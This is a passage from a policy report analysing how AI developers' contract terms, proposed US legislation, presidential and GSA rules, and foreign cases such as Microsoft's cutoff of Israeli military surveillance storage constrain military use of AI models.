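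There is little public evidence that accepting the Pentagon's terms paid well, because the value of the classified agreements is still secret. OpenAI, Google and xAI have visibly gained a place in systems that troops use every day, which should help them win larger Pentagon contracts.

### Whether other suppliers changed their terms

Only OpenAI is known to have tightened its terms after Anthropic's exclusion, with its addition of 2 March on domestic surveillance.

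Later agreements appear, from public information, to have been looser. Google reportedly gave up control of its safety settings in April, and the Pentagon announced the May agreements without mentioning any limit beyond the law. The announcement on Oracle's website (2026), for example, refers only to "lawful use".

No company after OpenAI has publicly shown a stricter limit than OpenAI's. The designation may have frightened the other companies into accepting the terms, but the timing is weak evidence for this. xAI agreed to "all lawful use" before the designation, and Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns. Several of the May suppliers mainly sell computing capacity and may never have wanted limits of their own. The full contracts could also contain restrictions that the companies have not mentioned.

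The Pentagon said in its May statement that using many suppliers would avoid "vendor lock-in", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Michael pointed out that any one model can fall behind its rivals. A customer with several models also has less reason to accept any one supplier's conditions.

### How the four companies compare

| Kind of influence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
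|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Good at the White House and several agencies; poor at the Pentagon since March | Good at the White House; its contract allows engineers to work inside military commands | Some, through its contracts; extent unknown | Some, through its contracts; extent unknown |
| Formal consultation | Promised in the 2025 agreement; has probably ended | Promised in the 2025 agreement; no sign that the March working group has met | Promised in the 2025 agreement, with extra seminars and briefings | Promised in the 2025 agreement; use unknown |
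| Contractual limits | Two firm limits, which lost their practical effect as the Pentagon removed Claude | Three, mostly tied to existing law and policy | Reported wording on surveillance and weapons; text secret | None reported |
| Sight of actual use | None on classified networks | Says it can verify its red lines; extent unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to stop a use | None once a model was installed | Says it controls its safety stack; no public test | No veto, as reported | Unknown |

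OpenAI appears to have kept the most say, but much of the evidence is the company's own account, since the contract's section on oversight is still secret. There is also no public case of OpenAI blocking something the military wanted to do. The military may not have tried anything OpenAI objects to, the classifiers may have missed an attempt, or an incident may remain secret.

Even a successful block might not achieve much. Suppose an officer using Maven asks ChatGPT to rank a list of houses to bomb, and OpenAI's classifier stops the request. If the application's builder has also made Grok available, the officer can send it the same list and have a ranking a few seconds later. OpenAI would only have kept its own model out of the decision. When Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, a single supplier's refusal could delay an operation. Now the other suppliers would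 probably have to refuse too.

Anthropic's refusal has a similar weakness. The Pentagon can no longer use Claude for the two purposes the company objected to, but it can use replacement models whose limits are looser or secret. The refusal did cause the Pentagon delay and extra work, and the public argument probably helped OpenAI get its wording on commercial data into its own contract. That wording may be the clearest effect of the refusal on the terms for military AI.

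## 2026: proposals to set the limits in law instead of in contracts

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to track Americans with bought data, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from doing so with another company's model, such as Grok. Starting in March 2026, members of Congress proposed rules that would cover every model the Pentagon uses. Over the same months, the White House and the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to reduce what suppliers could refuse.

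### The case against governing by contract

Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". Congress debates statutes in public, and they apply to everyone until Congress changes them, whereas a contract binds only its parties, who can amend it whenever they agree. The public learned of OpenAI's new surveillance terms from an internal memo that Sam Altman posted on X.

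The government is also an unusually powerful customer. It can end an ordinary federal contract when it likes, or order changes to the work. A supplier that objects must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards. If the supplier won a dispute about surveillance two years later, it would probably receive money, but the people under surveillance would receive nothing and might never hear of the case.

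A company's bargaining power also changes quickly. Claude was one of the few models available for classified work in January, but by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. A limit on surveillance was as useful to the public in May as in January, but a company was much less likely to obtain one.

### The case for contracts

Contracts can change much faster than laws. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms in three days. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Meanwhile, companies release new models many times a year.

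A developer also knows things about its model that lawmakers don't, so it can prohibit a task that the current version does badly and allow it when a later version does better. Bowne's study found that AI firms wanted deals they could revise quickly, which suits limits that change with the model. Basumallik and colleagues at LawAI suggest that Congress could avoid outdated rules by making them expire after one or two years.

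Tillipman (2026) herself sees some value in what a supplier can negotiate, arguing in an academic paper that OpenAI's control over its cloud and safety software might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the explicit bans Anthropic wanted. But she thought the public had focused on the wrong question, and that the government's bigger failure was that it had not secured enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when buying commercial AI.

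Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* describes the dispute as a "procurement disagreement", in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. This explains well why Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it doesn't fit surveillance, because the people whose records the Pentagon analyses have no part in the sale. It therefore seems reasonable to set limits based on a model's reliability in contracts, while limits that protect the public need a law.

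### Data that the government can buy

The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need one to get a record of someone's past movements from a phone company. But agencies have argued that the ruling covers data they force a company to hand over, not data that anyone can buy. Many phone apps collect users' locations, which data brokers buy and resell. An agency may therefore be able to buy records much like those it would need a warrant to demand.

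AI makes those purchases far more revealing. Suppose a broker sells a month of movements for 40,000 phones in one town, with a number in place of each owner's name. An analyst might need two hours per phone to work out where the owner sleeps and who lives at that address. The whole town would take one person about 40 years, so in practice the agency would look only at people it already suspected. With a model doing most of this analysis, the agency could profile everyone and then look up who attended a particular protest, and the purchase would be as lawful as before.

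### What Congress and the administration proposed

Under an "any lawful use" clause, a company gives up its own limits but can still refuse to help break the law. If Congress bans a use, every supplier can therefore refuse it without breaching its contract, including those that asked for no limits. The ban does not give suppliers a right to insist on stricter limits.

| Measure | Who proposed it | Latest known status | What a company may refuse |
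|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Sent to committee in June | Wider, especially on surveillance |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Senator Mark Kelly | Sent to committee in June; the Senate defence bill uses large parts | Somewhat wider on weapons |
| Senate defence bill | Senate Armed Services Committee | Approved by the committee in June; not law | Wider on weapons and surveillance |
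| House defence bill | House Armed Services Committee | Passed by the House; not law | Little change |
| Bill on large AI contractors | Senators of both parties | Proposed by October | Little change |
| National security memorandum | President Trump | Signed on 5 June | Narrower |
| GSA contract clause | GSA | Second draft, from June | Much narrower in the first draft, less so in the second |

### Schiff's bill and its exceptions

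Senator Schiff, a California Democrat, wanted to "codify" Anthropic's red lines, according to a news report reposted by TechYes. He introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. The bill would make a named commander accountable for each attack, or class of attacks, by an AI weapon, and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". It would also limit the weapon to a set time, area and group of targets.

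The bill does not require a person to approve each strike, so an officer could probably still send drones to hunt for missile launchers along a coast. Anthropic's terms seem to have ruled that out, so the bill would restrict weapons less than the red line that inspired it.

The bill also exempts systems used only against incoming missiles and similar threats, if there is too little time for a person to approve each shot and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously injured. A written exception like this would have settled much of the argument between Amodei and Michael about missile defence.

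On surveillance, the bill is stricter than OpenAI's contract. It bars the Pentagon from using AI "with the intent, purpose, or outcome of" tracking the location of anyone in the United States, including with brokers' data, unless a court order or similar legal authority permits it. The ban covers outcomes as well as intent, so an analyst who profiled a whole town while looking for one foreign agent could not defend himself by saying he was only after the agent. The bill also bans using AI to infer people's religion or political identity, or to buy Americans' personal data from brokers. An agency could apparently still buy the data without using AI, but the other bans would restrict how it could use it.

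One exception could undo much of this. The surveillance rules do not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Directive 3000.09 has a similar exclusion, which makes sense in a policy about weapons. In a ban on surveillance, it could exempt an AI agent that sorts phone records by itself, which is the kind of software the ban needs to cover. Another passage applies the surveillance rules to all Pentagon activities, including intelligence analysis, so a court might read the exception narrowly, but correcting the wording would be safer.

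The bill would also require reports to Congress every six months on significant operational uses of AI, including incidents that killed or injured civilians. Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. The reports would give congressional committees a better chance of learning about such a case, but the developer might still not find out.

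Other Democrats introduced narrower bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's March bill would limit the Pentagon's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to TechYes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. On 4 June, Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the Senate. The bill, which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, would set requirements for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons.

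### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Most of these bills have little chance of passing on their own, but Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so members try to add their proposals to it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted rules that largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association.

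The committee's rules would require commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it chose its targets. The rules would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting.

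According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would essentially forbid lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the same flexible standard, so the bill would probably allow most of the weapons the directive allows. The bill's main advantage over the directive is that the Pentagon could not rewrite it. This would also make OpenAI's contract more useful, because the contract bans AI from independently directing weapons only where a law or policy requires human control.

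Basumallik and colleagues noted that the bill does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its reviews of autonomous weapons in urgent cases. The fiscal 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

Bloomberg Law also reported that the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. If the ban had no exceptions, the Pentagon could not use AI to follow a foreign spy in Washington. The Arms Control Association found the bill's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals, so there is more room to dispute what the bill covers. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the bill's privacy impact assessments and its requirement that the Pentagon review and verify AI models.

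The House bill mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. A subcommittee draft published by the House Armed Services Committee also included a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include stronger protections in the final act.

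By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A later text, dated 8 December, had not yet received a bill number (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The June provisions were therefore still proposals that Congress could change or drop.

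A separate Senate bill deals with models already in use. It would direct the Pentagon to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Better reporting could show whether limits work, but voluntary guidance would not give companies new grounds to refuse a request.

### Retaliation against suppliers

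Congress paid less attention to how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither the Arms Control Association's account of the June bills nor the review by Basumallik and colleagues mentions a measure against retaliation. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defence bill, has a purchasing chapter that covers supply chain risk information and reporting of other transaction agreements, but none of the chapter's section headings mention retaliation. Schiff's bill would protect individual whistleblowers. Companies that fear being treated as Anthropic was must still rely mainly on the courts, which have disagreed.

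A law against retaliation would be hard to write, because the government needs to be free to change suppliers. A Lawfare article raised the question of whether a future president should be able to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most people who sympathise with Anthropic would probably say yes. Congress could allow agencies to stop buying from a company because of its terms, but forbid them to pressure its other customers or call it a security risk for that reason alone. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

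### The president's memorandum

Trump took the opposite approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against these policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year.

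*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this provision of the memorandum as a duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. That description covers limits written into a contract, like Anthropic's. The memorandum's own wording about disabling systems could create more trouble for OpenAI, whose safety stack can block a prompt. OpenAI could argue that blocking one request does not disable the system, but an officer whose request was blocked might disagree.

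The government has a good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off a system during a battle. But a rule against this could also weaken software that blocks unlawful surveillance, and the memorandum forbids such surveillance. Agencies could meet both aims by letting a government official override a block and recording every override. A later president could also replace the memorandum, as Trump replaced Biden's.

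### The government-wide contract clause

The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract requirements can spread beyond the military, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) noted. On 6 March, two months after Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt "any lawful use" terms, GSA proposed similar terms for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that agencies across the government can order from.

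The draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", according to Tillipman. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explained that the clause would have overridden the seller's terms of service, including ones the government had already accepted. For example, if an agency had wanted a model to decide by itself who should lose welfare benefits, a developer whose usage policy banned this could have refused only if the law also forbade it.

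GSA initially allowed only two weeks for comments. It then postponed the clause and extended the deadline to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association of federal suppliers, responded in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

The second draft, published on 17 June, has a narrower title about safeguarding data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. The new draft also adds protection for trade secrets and would give a supplier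 accused of a breach written notice and a chance to fix the problem before losing its contract.

These changes favour suppliers, so industry pressure probably had some effect. The same trade association, now called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, responded again on 3 August in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). There was no public sign of a final clause by early December. If GSA leaves the licence out of the final clause, companies selling through its catalogue will have more room to apply their usage policies than under the March draft. Individual agencies could still ask for "any lawful use" in their own contracts.

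## 2021 to 2026: company terms and defence ministries outside the United States

GSA's first draft would have stopped suppliers from enforcing their own terms against American agencies. Israel had reportedly put a similar rule into its main government cloud contract five years earlier. But the Israeli military also bought cloud services from Microsoft on ordinary terms, and in September 2025 Microsoft enforced those terms by shutting off some of the services.

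### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of people who were not suspects. Several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

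By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services. Three intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up plans for attacks. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military also used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then cross-checked the results with its own AI systems for choosing targets.

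Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew about the surveillance. The unit's commander met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in late 2021. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that the meeting was about cybersecurity, and that the company had never known about the surveillance. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

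### An inquiry that opened no recordings

Microsoft's terms of service ban the mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after press reports, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. This limitation doesn't explain why the review missed recordings on Microsoft's own servers.

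The staff who dealt with Unit 8200 may explain it better. IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that "those who knew most told the least". *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior people at Microsoft worried that some Israeli employees had not been fully open with headquarters. Several of those who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still its reservists.

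In August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor the law firm opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to read their content in this kind of investigation.

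Such records show how much a customer stores, where it stores it and which services it uses, because the cloud company needs that information for billing. If an intelligence agency keeps an enormous archive in the Netherlands and pays for AI services, a reviewer can see both facts without listening to any calls. But the records don't show whether the calls came from a few hundred suspects or most of a city's residents.

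To enforce its terms, Microsoft needed a leak from someone who had seen the data, even though it owned the servers. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access".

### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, along with their cloud storage and AI tools. He did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not confirm to AP that it was Unit 8200. The finding seems to contradict the Israeli army, which told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never helped it to store or process data.

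The ministry remained a customer. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation among the things the company still supplies. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel also continued. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests over its work for the Israeli military, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but told AP that the "vast majority" of the contract was intact. Microsoft did not answer when AP asked how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

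The unit may not have needed another subscription. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the Guardian's questions. An Israeli security official told AP that Microsoft's decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army.

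That may have been too confident. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described filings in the American prosecution of a man accused of joining the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Israel's domestic security service had given the FBI six recordings of calls on his phone lines. The service later said that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. His lawyers are using this to challenge the recordings, and the court had not ruled when the article appeared. If the filings are accurate, the military did not copy everything in time, and Microsoft's decision also hindered an ordinary criminal case. A company that cannot look at the data has no way to exempt the recordings a court needs when it blocks access.

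Microsoft also changed some of its own procedures. It is revising how it vets national security contracts before signing them, and it has given employees a way to report suspected misuse anonymously. It will also look at how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This last measure seems the most important to me, because an employee who is not allowed to tell headquarters what a customer is doing cannot help enforce the company's terms.

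Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left at the end of May 2026. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised his record and did not mention the inquiry. But according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, he left because of the inquiry, and several managers in the subsidiary's governance department left too.

Globes also reported that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that both sides expected to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Some of this business would have left Microsoft anyway, because the company lost the competition for Israel's government cloud in 2021 and civilian ministries have been moving to the winners, as Globes reported in *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

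### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon won that competition, for a contract called Project Nimbus. *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (Biddle, 2024) notes that the defence ministry and the army are both Nimbus customers. According to a Guardian investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the two companies agreed not to restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use their clouds, and not to suspend or withdraw Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service.

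Google has said that all its cloud customers must follow its terms, which forbid using its services to violate people's legal rights, according to Wikipedia's *Project Nimbus*. Even if that is true, it could make little difference. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon under Nimbus, and Amazon's lawyers found the same evidence as Microsoft's, Amazon could tell the ministry that the ministry was in breach, but the reported terms would require Amazon to keep the service running.

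The investigation also described a way around secrecy orders. According to The Wire, if a foreign court made Google or Amazon hand over Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel, the company would send the Israeli government a small payment based on the foreign country's dialling code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is +1. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

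Israel had a reasonable interest in some of this, because a government that keeps its ministries' records in foreign companies' clouds needs to know that a boycott campaign can't cut it off. In 2022 the Israeli justice ministry also warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to court orders restricting services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. But a promise to keep working during a boycott is much narrower than a promise to keep working whatever the customer does. Israel could have asked for only the first and left the companies free to act on a proven breach, perhaps after a notice period long enough to move essential systems.

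### Britain and France

Britain's Ministry of Defence gets much of its AI through large cloud and data suppliers. In September 2025 it chose Google to supply a "sovereign" cloud, which keeps the ministry's data in Britain on systems separate from Google's public service. That month it also announced a wider partnership with Palantir. Earlier that year, the British government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI memorandum mentions defence and security as possible areas of work.

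The public announcements of the Google deal focused on where the data would be stored and who would control it, and did not list any military use that Google could refuse. The British government set the country's published limits itself. A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and a 2024 directive sets out how the ministry's staff should apply its ethical principles for AI. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, and the British ministry, like the Pentagon, can rewrite its own policy.

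In January 2026 France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models. A framework agreement sets general terms for later orders. This one gives all the armed forces and several public bodies linked to the ministry, such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls.

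The ministry presented the agreement as a matter of sovereignty and did not publish a list of forbidden uses. Mistral has shown little reluctance about military work. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with the German defence company Helsing. It has released many of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose. The French forces could run one of those models without asking Mistral, and Mistral would have no restrictions on use to enforce.

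Both governments made these choices before Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic in February 2026, so the deals can't show whether that dispute changed European buyers' minds. The dispute did give them another reason for caution, because a British unit that relied on an American model could lose it, or find its safeguards altered, over an argument between the developer and Washington that didn't involve Britain. Microsoft's action in Israel is a more direct warning, because in that case an American company itself decided to cut off a foreign military. A French official could cite either case for buying from Mistral, but a French company can also refuse a customer, so controlling the machines protects a ministry better than the supplier's nationality does.

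### China

China's armed forces can often use a civilian model without dealing with its developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted a version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work, although Meta's policy forbade it.

Chinese developers' terms have had no greater visible effect. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which contains no such ban. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military purchasing documents named DeepSeek's models, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used one. There is no public sign that DeepSeek tried to enforce the earlier ban against the army. Doing so would be a large risk for a Chinese company, because the country's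 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

The armed forces also buy AI openly, from universities and younger private firms as well as the old state arms makers. These suppliers presumably negotiate over price and delivery, but none is publicly known to have won a limit on military use.

### When a supplier's terms bind a military customer

Microsoft could act against the Israeli defence ministry because it ran the servers, its contract left it free to stop the service, and someone had revealed what was on them. If any one of these had been missing, its terms would have had much less effect. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon run the servers but cannot stop the service. If a ministry runs Mistral's or DeepSeek's model on its own machines, the developer cannot switch it off. Anthropic had firm limits in its terms for Pentagon work,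 but it could not see or interrupt the military's use of Claude. OpenAI says it can both see and interrupt the use of its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. If the unpublished parts of its contract support that claim, it would be in a stronger position than Microsoft.

A company probably finds it easier to enforce its terms against a foreign ministry than against its own government, which can investigate it, regulate it and drive away its other customers. Israel could move its business elsewhere, but it could not bar Microsoft's American customers from working with the company, as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic's customers. Microsoft also gave up only part of one foreign contract.

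Even then, a supplier mostly controls only its own product. Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its recordings, because several companies sell storage. It would have found it much harder to replace a model its analysts had built their work around, as the Pentagon learned when it removed Claude. A supplier's terms therefore have most effect when the customer depends on its product. But a ministry that notices this has good reason to demand terms like those of Nimbus, or to run the model itself.
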